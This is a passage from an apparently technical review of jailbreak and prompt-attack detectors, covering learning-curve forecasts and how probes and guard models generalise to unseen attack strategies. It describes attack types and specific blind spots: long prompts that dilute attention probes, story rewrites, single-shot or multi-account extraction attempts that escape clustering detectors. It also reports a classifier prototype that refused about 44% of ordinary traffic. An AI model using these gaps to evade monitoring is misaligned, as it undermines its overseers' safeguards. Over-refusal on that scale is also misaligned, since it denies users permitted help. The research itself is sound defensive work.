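The evidence on which formula works best is mixed. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 data sets, in which 86 curves fitted at least one formula well. The exponential with a floor fitted best in 64 cases and the power law with a floor in 13. But that study only measured how well each formula matched the points it was fitted to. Several studies that tested extrapolation favoured the power law with a floor. In the largest study in their review, it often fitted well but did not clearly beat the alternatives. The power law with a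 floor is a reasonable default, but a team should fit at least one other formula and treat the gap between the forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

Some curves don't fall steadily. In Ding's experiments, the error of one regression method on California house prices rose for a while as the data grew. None of the four formulas allows for such a rise.

### How far off forecasts can be

A small error in the predicted miss rate can cause a large error in the estimate of how much data is needed, because the curve is nearly flat near the target. In the invented example, aiming for a miss rate of 5.1% instead of 5% reduces the requirement from 256,000 attacks to 212,000.

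In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) fitted four formulas to an ImageNet classifier's results from up to 600,000 images. The classifier needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. The predicted accuracies at 900,000 images were off by only 1% to 6%, but the estimates of how many images the classifier needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

The formula that predicts accuracy best can be the worst guide to how much data to collect. With a tenth of ImageNet, a formula based on the arctangent function predicted accuracy with a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 23.9 for the power law. Using the arctangent formula to plan data collection would have led to collecting about 4.5 million images, five times as many as necessary.

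Long extrapolations are worse still. Nechaev and colleagues fitted curves to results from at most 50 diseased X-rays and estimated how many would be needed to reach an AUC of 0.9. With an image model that had no special training on X-rays, 14 of the 21 estimates were above a million cases. An estimate that large is good evidence that the model is unsuitable, but a poor basis for a budget. Ding marks any estimate more than ten times the largest measured size as unreliable. One marked estimate was 2.8 billion examples, from a data set with 1,000 rows. The same rule would mark the invented estimate of 256,000 attacks, which is 16 times the largest measured size.

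Estimates of how much data is needed are also sensitive to small changes in the fitted floor when the target error is close to it. In a data set for predicting which telephone customers would leave, Ding's target error was 0.15 and the fitted floor was 0.137, so the estimate was 16,539 customers. Raising the floor to 0.140 would nearly double that estimate.

Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each one. They simulated this for a range of accuracy targets. In the worst case on ImageNet, using a power law meant collecting only 43% of the necessary data after one round and 85% after five. They then added a safety margin by aiming above the real target, and chose the size of the margin by running the same simulation on an older data set. With the margin and five rounds, the worst case rose to 107% of the necessary data. With the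 margin and only one round, the simulation collected more than 24 times the necessary data on one set of driving images.

Collecting data in rounds suits a team that keeps receiving new attacks anyway. But the simulations drew every round from the same pool of images, while real attackers may change their methods between rounds.

### Why miss rates can jump

Many published learning curves show log loss instead of miss rate. If the detector assigns an attack probability $p$ of being an attack, the log loss for that attack is $-\ln p$, which falls whenever $p$ rises. The miss rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold. The table shows both measures for one invented attack as the training data grows, with the threshold at 0.5.

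| Training attacks | Score | Log loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Missed |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Missed |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.73 | Missed |
| 8,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Caught |

Across thousands of unrelated attacks, such jumps would average out. But attacks that use the same strategy often have similar scores and can cross the threshold together. For example, most of the optimised-string attacks on Llama-2 scored just below MTK's threshold. If more training data had raised those scores a little, MTK's miss rate would have dropped suddenly. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) notes that pass-or-fail measures can produce this kind of jump, and cites a study that traced language model abilities that seemed to appear suddenly largely to such measures.

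Setting the threshold also adds noise to the measured miss rate. If a team sets a 1% false-positive rate using 1,000 harmless prompts, the ten highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. The miss rate then goes up or down with the threshold even if the detector is no better or worse. Using more harmless prompts reduces this noise.

Exponents also depend on the measure. Hestness and colleagues scored the same image classifiers by whether the first guess was right and by whether any of the first five was. The exponent was 0.31 for the first measure and 0.49 for the second. A team therefore can't use the exponent from a log-loss curve to forecast a miss rate. Log loss can keep falling just because the detector becomes more confident about attacks it already catches. Both curves are still worth plotting, because a steady fall in log loss suggests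 that the detector is learning even when the miss rate seems stuck.

### When the best classifier depends on the amount of data

Detectors with different exponents can switch rank as the training data grows. Suppose that after training on 1,000 attacks, detector A misses 10% of attacks and detector B misses 16%, and that their exponents are 0.1 and 0.3. If neither has a floor, B overtakes A at about 10,500 training attacks, where both miss 7.9%. A team that compared them only at 1,000 attacks would choose A, even if it planned to train on more than 10,500.

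Batson and Kahn (2025), in *Scaling laws in jet classification*, found large differences in exponents on a particle physics problem. Jets are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, and the task was to tell jets that start with a top quark from those that start with lighter particles. They trained six classifiers on simulated jets, using up to 1.2 million jets for most of the classifiers, and measured log loss. Nearest-neighbour classifiers label a jet by the most similar jets in the training data.

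| Classifier | How it represents jets | Exponent without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | By the cost of rearranging one jet's energy into another's | 0.105 |
| Neural network | By coordinates that approximate a similar cost | 0.101 |
| Nearest neighbours | By the same coordinates | 0.078 |
| Neural network | By 313 features of energies and angles | 0.064 |
| Logistic regression | By the same 313 features | 0.063 |
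| Nearest neighbours | By the same 313 features | 0.037 |

The ranking of the six classifiers changed five times as the training set grew. The classifier in the first row was last at 1,000 jets but overtook two others by 30,000. The neural network with 313 features led at every size, although the extrapolated curves suggest that the other neural network may beat it with more data than Batson and Kahn had.

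The choice of formula changed the exponents more than the choice of classifier did. When Batson and Kahn added a floor, the leading neural network's exponent rose from 0.064 to 0.31 and the other network's rose from 0.101 to 0.19, which reversed their order. Part of the change may come from the range of sizes, because the fits with a floor also included very small and very large training sets. The fits with a floor still predicted that the second network would eventually overtake the leading one, because its floor was lower (0.13 against 0.19). An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without the floor from the same fit.

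Crossing curves are common outside physics too. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 data sets. Logistic regression, the simpler model, tended to do better with little data, and the trees with more. The curves for a probe and a guard model might cross in the same way, so a team should compare the two at several training set sizes before choosing one.

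### Why error might follow a power law

Novikov derives the shape of a learning curve from how often different situations occur. In the simplest version of the model, a learner meets situations at random and can handle each one after seeing it once. If situation $k$ has probability $p_k$, the expected error after $n$ examples is the probability that the next situation is new:

$$E(n) = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

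Each term is the chance that the next situation is $k$, multiplied by the chance that none of the first $n$ was. Suppose the situations are 100 equally common attack strategies. The error is then $0.99^n$, which falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 attacks and 0.7% after 500.

The result is different if a few strategies are common and many are rare. Suppose the frequency of the $k$-th most common strategy is proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means that rare strategies make up more of the total. For large $n$, the error then follows a power law with exponent

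$$b = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the second and third most common strategies are a quarter and a ninth as frequent as the first, and the exponent is 1/2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is 1/3. The detector learns the common strategies early, and later improvements depend on rarer ones, which take longer to turn up. Novikov notes that researchers studying neural networks had independently derived the same formula.

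Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation. It assumes that one example of a strategy is enough for a detector to learn it, and that learning one strategy never helps with another. Neither assumption held for Candogan and colleagues' detector.

Novikov also warns that a curve's shape doesn't show what caused it. Averaging many learners that improve exponentially at different rates can produce a power law, and so can a single model that learns some patterns much faster than others. An exponent of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a detector is gradually learning rare strategies. To find out, a team would have to sort the remaining misses by strategy and check whether those strategies had few training examples.

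The model also shows why a curve can give a poor forecast for real attacks even if it fits the team's own data perfectly. Novikov considers a learner that trains on one mix of situations and then faces another. If the training data contains situation $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the error becomes

$$E(n) = \sum_k p_k (1-\pi_k)^n$$

where $p_k$ is now the probability of meeting the situation in use. For a strategy that is absent from the training data, $\pi_k$ is zero and its term stays at $p_k$ however large $n$ becomes. If such strategies account for 5% of real attacks, the miss rate can never fall below 5% in this model, while a test set with the same gaps as the training data would show it falling towards zero. A real detector can do better only if what it learns from known strategies carries over to the missing ones.

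## Whether gains on known strategies carry over to unseen ones

A learning curve usually shows error on strategies that a team already has, but the team also wants to know how many attacks using unseen strategies will get through. It might argue that the miss rate on known strategies falls predictably as the training data grows and that the miss rate on unseen strategies falls with it, so the curve can forecast both.

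The claim about known strategies is reasonable if the team fitted its curve carefully and checked it against withheld results. The claim that error on unseen strategies falls along with error on known ones is much weaker. Detectors with nearly equal error on familiar attacks can have very different error on unfamiliar ones, and one guard model improved greatly on unfamiliar inputs while its results on familiar ones stayed the same.

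### Evidence from image classifiers

The main evidence that the two rates move together comes from image classification. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested many classifiers on images from the same source as their training data and on images from a different source, such as newly collected photographs or satellite pictures from later years. Classifiers that did better on the familiar images usually did better on the unfamiliar ones too, and the relationship was regular enough to predict one accuracy from the other. It held across model designs, training set sizes and training times.

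The relationship is a straight line once both accuracies have been transformed:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{known}})$$

Here $A_{\text{known}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers. The table shows what would happen to a detector that followed such a line with the invented values $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$.

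| Error on known strategies | Error on unseen strategies | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% | 28.9 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |

The gap between a detector's performance on known and unseen strategies is large at first but shrinks as the detector improves. A team that knew the line relating the two could convert a forecast for known strategies into one for unseen strategies.

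The pattern has exceptions even for images. Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificially corrupted pictures and for tissue slides from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where classifiers that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. It argues that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they chose to compare.

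New jailbreak strategies are also harder for a detector than new photographs are for an image classifier. A new photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, and the photographer wasn't trying to fool a classifier. A new attack strategy may have none of the features the detector relies on, and attackers keep the strategies that get through.

### Shortcut learning

A classifier has learned a shortcut if it relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't necessarily connected to what the label means. Suppose a team collects 5,000 attacks from a forum whose users put a title in capital letters above every prompt, and 5,000 harmless prompts from customer emails, which never have such titles. A detector that flags titles in capitals will separate the two sets perfectly, but it will miss an attack in Morse code if the attacker leaves out the title, and it will flag a harmless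 prompt from the same forum.

Collecting another 5,000 examples from each source won't help, because none of them contradicts the rule that prompts with titles are attacks. The learning curve will still fall towards zero on a random split, and its shape won't reveal the problem. The team needs harmless prompts with titles and attacks without them. Wu and Wei's harmless prompts in the same wrappers as the attacks served this purpose.

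Some features that fail on new strategies aren't shortcuts in this sense. Many role-play attacks tell the model that it has no restrictions, so a detector that looks for such statements has learned a real feature of role-play attacks, but one that doesn't help it catch ciphers. Better examples of harmless prompts can remove a shortcut, but they can't teach a detector about a strategy that has nothing in common with the ones in training.

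### Leaving out whole data sets

Fomin measured how much a random split overstates a detector's performance on new sources. The experiment used about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public data sets. The prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless emails and questions. The main detector was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations at the end of the user's message.

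The probe's AUC was 0.996 when every data set contributed to both training and testing. Fomin then merged two closely related data sets and, for each of the remaining 17, trained a new probe on the others and tested it on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs in which the probe ranked a harmless prompt above an attack rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

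| Guarded model | AUC, random split | AUC, data set left out | Pairs ranked wrongly, random split | Pairs ranked wrongly, data set left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.2% | 17.1% |

Both Qwen probes beat the Llama probe on the random split but did much worse than it on left-out data, so a team that compared them only on known sources would have chosen the wrong probe for unseen ones.

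The loss also varied widely between data sets. Six came with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without the rest of the data set in training. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Data set | Contents | Accuracy, rest of data set in training | Accuracy, data set left out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
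| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

On Mosscap, which contains only attacks, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On Enron, which contains only harmless emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each data set, so the small gaps between them are unreliable. The result for a given data set also depended on the guarded model. When InjecAgent (prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools) was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught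 none.

Miss rates at a realistic threshold were much higher than one would expect from the AUC. When the Llama probe flagged 3.0% of prompts from harmless data sets that it hadn't trained on, it caught 55.6% of jailbreaks. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it caught 20.4%.

The gap remained when Fomin looked only at data sets with both attacks and harmless prompts. This restriction matters because most of the data sets contain only one kind of prompt, and a classifier could identify a prompt's data set 96.6% of the time, so detectors could have used the data set as a shortcut. The gap averaged 12.5 percentage points of accuracy across five of the mixed data sets, after excluding a sixth that is 95% malicious.

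Fomin then tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, six with Llama-3.1-8B and the last with Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | Change on left-out data, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalising the detector if its features reveal the data set | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
| Giving examples from small data sets much more weight | −1.0 |
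| Giving examples from small data sets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 features that look like shortcuts | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of prompt injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference overall. Some of the information that identifies a data set apparently also helps identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

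The link between shortcuts and the gap is still unproven. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to examine the 50 features with the largest weights in a detector. Fourteen of them lost more than half their weight, or switched from counting towards an attack to counting against one, when one of the data sets was left out of training. Deleting all fourteen changed the AUC on left-out data by only 0.1 percentage points because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

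Part of the fall in AUC may also come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes. A probe can rank the prompts within a data set correctly and still score all of them too high or too low. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across data sets. A deployed detector would also suffer from such shifts, because it has to use a threshold chosen in advance.

The experiment is stronger evidence about new sources than about new strategies. Even when Fomin left out both main jailbreak collections at once, mixed collections that also contain jailbreaks, such as Jayavibhav, apparently stayed in the training data.

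### Leaving out types of attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) held out some attack methods from training. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open models to predict whether each attempt would succeed. On known methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

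They then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning did consistently better. A probe that does worse than guessing has learned features that tend to give the wrong answer on the new method, and training on more examples of the old methods could make it rely on those features more.

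These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreak detectors. The data contained only attacks, so the probes' task was to separate successful attacks from failed ones, not to recognise harmless prompts. A detector can correctly flag an attack without predicting whether it would have worked.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested detection itself and got much better results. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts. With a random split, it missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on average over 30 runs. They then held out five types of jailbreak, one at a time.

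| Held-out type | Related types left in training | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model (the model must act as a more powerful one) | Two other kinds of privilege escalation | 0% |
| Sudo mode (the user claims administrator access) | Two other kinds of privilege escalation | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Two other kinds of privilege escalation | 4% |
| Character role-play | Other kinds of pretending | 4% |
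| Ethical appeal (a moral argument for breaking the rules) | None | 8% |

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the low miss rates for privilege escalation to the related types left in training, and conclude that detectors are more likely to miss attacks with more distinct strategies. The order of the results fits this explanation. Even the worst miss rate is low, but it may be an underestimate. The team labelled only ten ethical appeals by hand. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the remaining jailbreaks, so some ethical appeals may have stayed in the training data with a different label.

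The five types also had a lot in common. A classifier that used only word frequencies caught 95.7% of known jailbreaks, and typical keywords in the jailbreaks included "openai", "ethical", "guidelines" and "dan" (the name of a popular persona). Most of these prompts evidently discuss the model and its rules, whatever their strategy. Hawkins and colleagues also excluded random-looking strings and attacks in other languages, which would have shared much less vocabulary with the training data. By the calculation used earlier for ten held-out strategies, a detector that catches at least 90% of each of five types could still fail on up to 45% of types in general.

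The two studies are therefore consistent. Gains carried over well when the held-out attacks resembled the training attacks in features the detector could use, and poorly when the useful features differed from one attack method to the next.

### Long prompts and story attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's probes on several kinds of unfamiliar attack at once. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 conversations in which a user starts innocently and gradually turns to an attack. With one exception, they had no training examples of three other kinds of attack:

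- harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens
- short attacks modified by published jailbreak methods
- short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories

The table gives the share of attacks that four probes missed.

| Test attacks | In the training data? | Linear probe with a plain average | Attention probe | Attention probe with long prompts in training | Selected probe |
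|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| Long prompts | Only for one probe | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Published jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Story attacks | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token before it averages their scores. In a prompt with a million tokens, even tiny weights on harmless code can add up and outweigh a short harmful passage. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a long prompt can't dilute the passage in the same way.

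Error on short attacks poorly predicted error on other attacks. The attention probe missed 1.4 percentage points more short attacks than the selected probe, but 85 points more long ones. A design from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, missed 9.3% of short attacks, slightly fewer than the attention probe. But it missed 42.3% of published jailbreaks, almost 18 times as many as the attention probe.

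Even probes with the same design and training data generalised differently. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data consisting of short attacks and harmless prompts. This reduced the overall test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical version. The best version on the test data was often much better than the one they kept, but they couldn't identify it from the validation data.

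A better design and more varied training data both helped, but against different attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe reached 3.0% without training on any long prompts. Neither change solved the story attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, also missed 20.7% of them. Including a kind of attack in the training data wasn't always enough either. All four probes missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks even though the training data included them, though 41 examples may have been too few.

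The probes' false-positive rates differed somewhat, but not enough to explain the largest gaps. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts and the attention probe flagged none. Some other designs did have low miss rates because they flagged indiscriminately. A linear probe with a running average missed only 14.2% of story attacks, but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

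### New formats and new policies

A guard model can also improve on unfamiliar inputs without improving on familiar ones. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 safe and unsafe cases from public data and presented each in up to five formats: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a log of an AI agent's actions, and a log of several agents working together. They fine-tuned a guard model with 600 million parameters on the resulting 8,482 examples. Part of the training objective was to make the model's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats.

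The model's F1 score combines the share of unsafe cases it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. On eight familiar benchmarks with prompts and responses, average F1 fell from 78.4 to 78.0. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, it rose by an average of 45 points.

| Benchmark | What is unfamiliar | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With added policy data |
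|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | The format of the agent logs | 9.83 | 66.40 | 66.54 |
| PolicyGuardBench | A written policy that the agent must follow | 4.26 | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | A policy that can change with each example | 56.67 | 74.93 | 75.32 |

New data can have a narrow benefit, as the last column shows. When Pham and colleagues added examples with explicit safety policies, F1 rose by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench but by less than half a point on the other two benchmarks, even though one of them, DynaBench, also tests written policies. The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, so the only clear gain was on data similar to the added examples.

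The training method mattered as well as the data. Without the objective that pulled the formats together, the same examples gave an F1 of only 42.58 on ATBench and 37.61 on PolicyGuardBench. These benchmarks vary the format and the rules but don't isolate new attack strategies. The results still show that scores can stay flat on familiar tests while improving a lot elsewhere.

### A detector that caught almost everything

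AdvGuard, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, has the best result on held-out attacks. It detects attempts to extract hidden instructions, and it caught every attack from three of the four held-out families and 99.9% of those from the fourth, an average of 99.98%, with no false positives.

Unlike the other detectors, AdvGuard compares each of a user's queries with that user's earlier ones and links it to the most similar one if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request creates a large cluster of linked queries. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a neural network classifies them by the strength and arrangement of the links, without receiving any of the text. A separate classifier processes the text of single queries, but on its own it caught only 69% of attacks.

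This design probably explains much of the carry-over. The four families work by paraphrasing, optimisation, trial and error by a trained agent, and random mutation. Although their wording and methods are new, they all send many similar queries, which is the property AdvGuard measures. This is real generalisation, and it should extend to other attackers who send many similar queries. It won't extend to an attack that succeeds at the first attempt, or to one spread over many accounts, which the study excludes. The network also examines a cluster only once it contains 30 queries.

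The harmless data may also have made the task easier. Much of it consists of school maths problems, sentences from film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, which are unlikely to form the same kind of cluster. When the study mixed attacks into ordinary conversations, the statistical test alone caught at least 99.7% of them, with false-positive rates of 0%, 3.5% and 6.7% on three sets of conversations. If that test does almost as well without any examples of attacks, a high score on held-out families is weak evidence of what the detector learned from the other families.

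AdvGuard did worse on harder tests. With all four families mixed into real conversations from WildChat, it caught 98.0% of attacks and flagged 3.4% of harmless queries. On jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for, it caught 93.7% and flagged 10.1% of harmless queries. LLM Guard, an existing filter, caught the same share of jailbreaks and flagged 12.7% of harmless queries. A stricter test of the original result would use harmless users who also repeat themselves, for example by asking for twenty versions of the same cover letter.

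### What a curve for known strategies can forecast

A well-fitted curve can forecast how a detector will do on more attacks from the same strategies and sources. A forecast for unseen strategies also depends on how the gap between the miss rates on known and unseen strategies changes as the training data grows. The table shows three scenarios for the invented detector from earlier, whose miss rate on known strategies falls from 20% towards a floor of 4%. In all three, the detector misses 40% of attacks from unseen strategies after training on 1,000 attacks.

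| Training attacks | Known strategies | Unseen, constant gap | Unseen, shrinking gap | Unseen, separate floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 12% | 32% | 22% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 8% | 28% | 13% | 32.5% |
| 64,000 | 6% | 26% | 8.5% | 31.3% |
| 256,000 | 5% | 25% | 6.3% | 30.6% |

If the gap is constant, each percentage point gained on known strategies is also gained on unseen ones, so the team can measure the gap once and add it to the forecast. If the gap shrinks, the forecast for known strategies becomes a better guide to unseen ones as the data grows, much as it would if detectors followed Miller and colleagues' line. With a separate floor, the miss rate falls by three quarters on known strategies but by less than a quarter on unseen ones. The curve for known strategies then doesn't show that progress on unseen ones has nearly stopped.

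None of the six studies of detectors and guard models described here measured error on held-out strategies at several training set sizes, so they don't show which pattern is most common. They do suggest that a shrinking gap is plausible for strategies with close relatives in the training data, such as the three kinds of privilege escalation. They also suggest that a separate floor is more likely when a new attack lacks the features the detector uses, or when the detector's design keeps it from recognizing the attack. For example, more short attacks would probably not have helped the attention probe handle million-token prompts, because the problem was how it averaged the tokens.

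To tell the three scenarios apart, a team needs a separate curve for held-out strategies, with its own floor. One measurement isn't enough, because all three scenarios start at 40%. By 16,000 attacks, the shrinking gap leads to 13%, while the other two scenarios lead to 28% and 32.5%. A test with enough held-out strategies could easily distinguish the shrinking gap from the other two, but a constant gap and a separate floor would be harder to tell apart.

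The team should also plot each held-out strategy separately. Suppose a detector's miss rate falls to 2% on nine held-out strategies and stays at 100% on the tenth. An attacker who finds the tenth strategy will get through every time, but the average miss rate levels off at 11.8%, which looks like a moderate weakness across all ten.

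## More examples of each strategy, or more strategies

A training set with $K$ strategies and $n$ examples of each contains $K \times n$ attacks. Ten strategies with 100 examples each and 100 strategies with ten examples each both total 1,000 attacks, so they fall at the same point on the horizontal axis of a learning curve that plots error against the total. But the two sets may differ greatly in how well they prepare a detector for a strategy it has never seen.

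### Variation between strategies and within them

Suppose a team wants to estimate a detector's average miss rate over all strategies. It draws $K$ strategies at random, tests $n$ examples of each and averages the results. The miss rate it measures for any one strategy can differ from the overall average for two reasons. The strategy may be harder or easier to catch than most, which adds a variance $B$, and the $n$ examples may be unusually hard or easy for that strategy, which adds $W/n$. Averaging over $K$ independent strategies divides the sum by $K$:

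$$\text{variance} = \frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{Kn}$$

More examples of the same strategies shrink only the second term, while more strategies shrink both.

The table uses the invented values $B = 0.04$ and $W = 0.16$. They would fit a detector that misses about 28% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between strategies.

| Strategies | Examples of each | Total attacks | Variance | Standard error of the miss rate |
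|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.00416 | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.00402 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.00056 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00020 | 1.4 points |

Collecting ten times as many examples of the ten strategies cuts the variance by about 3%, while spreading the original 1,000 examples over 100 strategies cuts it by about 87%. With ten strategies, 1,000 attacks give an estimate about as precise as 48 attacks that each use a different random strategy, and adding more examples of the same ten strategies could not raise that figure above 50.

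New strategies usually cost more to find than new examples. If finding a strategy costs $s$ and adding an example costs $e$, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{s}{e}}$$

With the values above, if adding a strategy costs as much as adding 100 examples, the best choice is 20 examples per strategy. A budget worth 10,000 examples then buys about 83 strategies. Spending the same budget on ten strategies with 900 examples each would give seven times the variance, and 99 strategies with one example each would give three and a half times the variance.

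The formula is exact for measuring a miss rate on randomly drawn strategies. It is only an analogy for training, because a detector doesn't average its examples. The reason that more examples stop helping still applies, though. More examples of the same strategies can't correct a shortcut that those strategies share, whereas new strategies probably would.

The analogy fails in other ways. A detector may need several examples to learn a strategy at all, so the last row of the table could be a poor way to train one. Learning one strategy may also help it catch another, as when Candogan and colleagues' detector trained on GCG caught most Adaptive attacks. A hundred role-play templates aren't independent draws from the pool of strategies, so counting them as $K = 100$ would exaggerate the benefit.

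### What theory proves about learning from many tasks

Machine-learning theorists have studied the same trade-off with tasks in place of strategies. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) considers a learner that receives examples of many related tasks, all drawn at random from one source. The learner uses these examples to choose a set of candidate rules, such as all the rules that rely on certain features. Baxter proved that if there are enough tasks and enough examples of each, a set that contains good rules for the training tasks will very probably contain a good rule for a new task from the same source. Examples from all the tasks help the learner choose the features, so each task can need fewer examples as the number of tasks grows.

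The learner still needs labelled examples of the new task to pick the right rule from the set. For a jailbreak detector, the theorem therefore applies to how easily a team can extend the detector to a strategy they have seen, not to whether the detector catches that strategy the first time.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) removed that requirement in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Their learner receives only unlabelled data from the new task. They proved a bound on how far its error on new tasks can exceed its measured error on the training tasks. One part of the bound shrinks as each task's sample grows, but the other shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. With ten tasks, that second part remains however many examples each task has, like $B/K$ in the formula above.

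Both results support collecting more strategies, but a team can't use either to work out how many it needs. They give upper limits on error, which can be far above the actual error, and they assume that new tasks come from the same random source as the old ones. Attackers who search for a detector's gaps break that assumption. The theorems also concern tasks with both kinds of label, so a strategy counts as a task only if the data includes both attacks and harmless prompts that use it.

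### Classifiers trained from written rules

A team that generates its own data can control the number of strategies and the number of examples of each separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* later improved. They started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describes harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as the chemistry of cooking. A language model without safety training wrote requests on each topic and answered them, and another model filtered out refusals. The team then translated and paraphrased the text, applied known jailbreak techniques to it, and combined several of these transformations. With this method, a team can get more requests by adding rules, and more strategies or variants by adding transformations.

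They built two systems this way. The first was a prototype, tested in a bounty programme that invited 405 participants. About 183 were active, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its success shows little about how well a detector that is practical to deploy would work.

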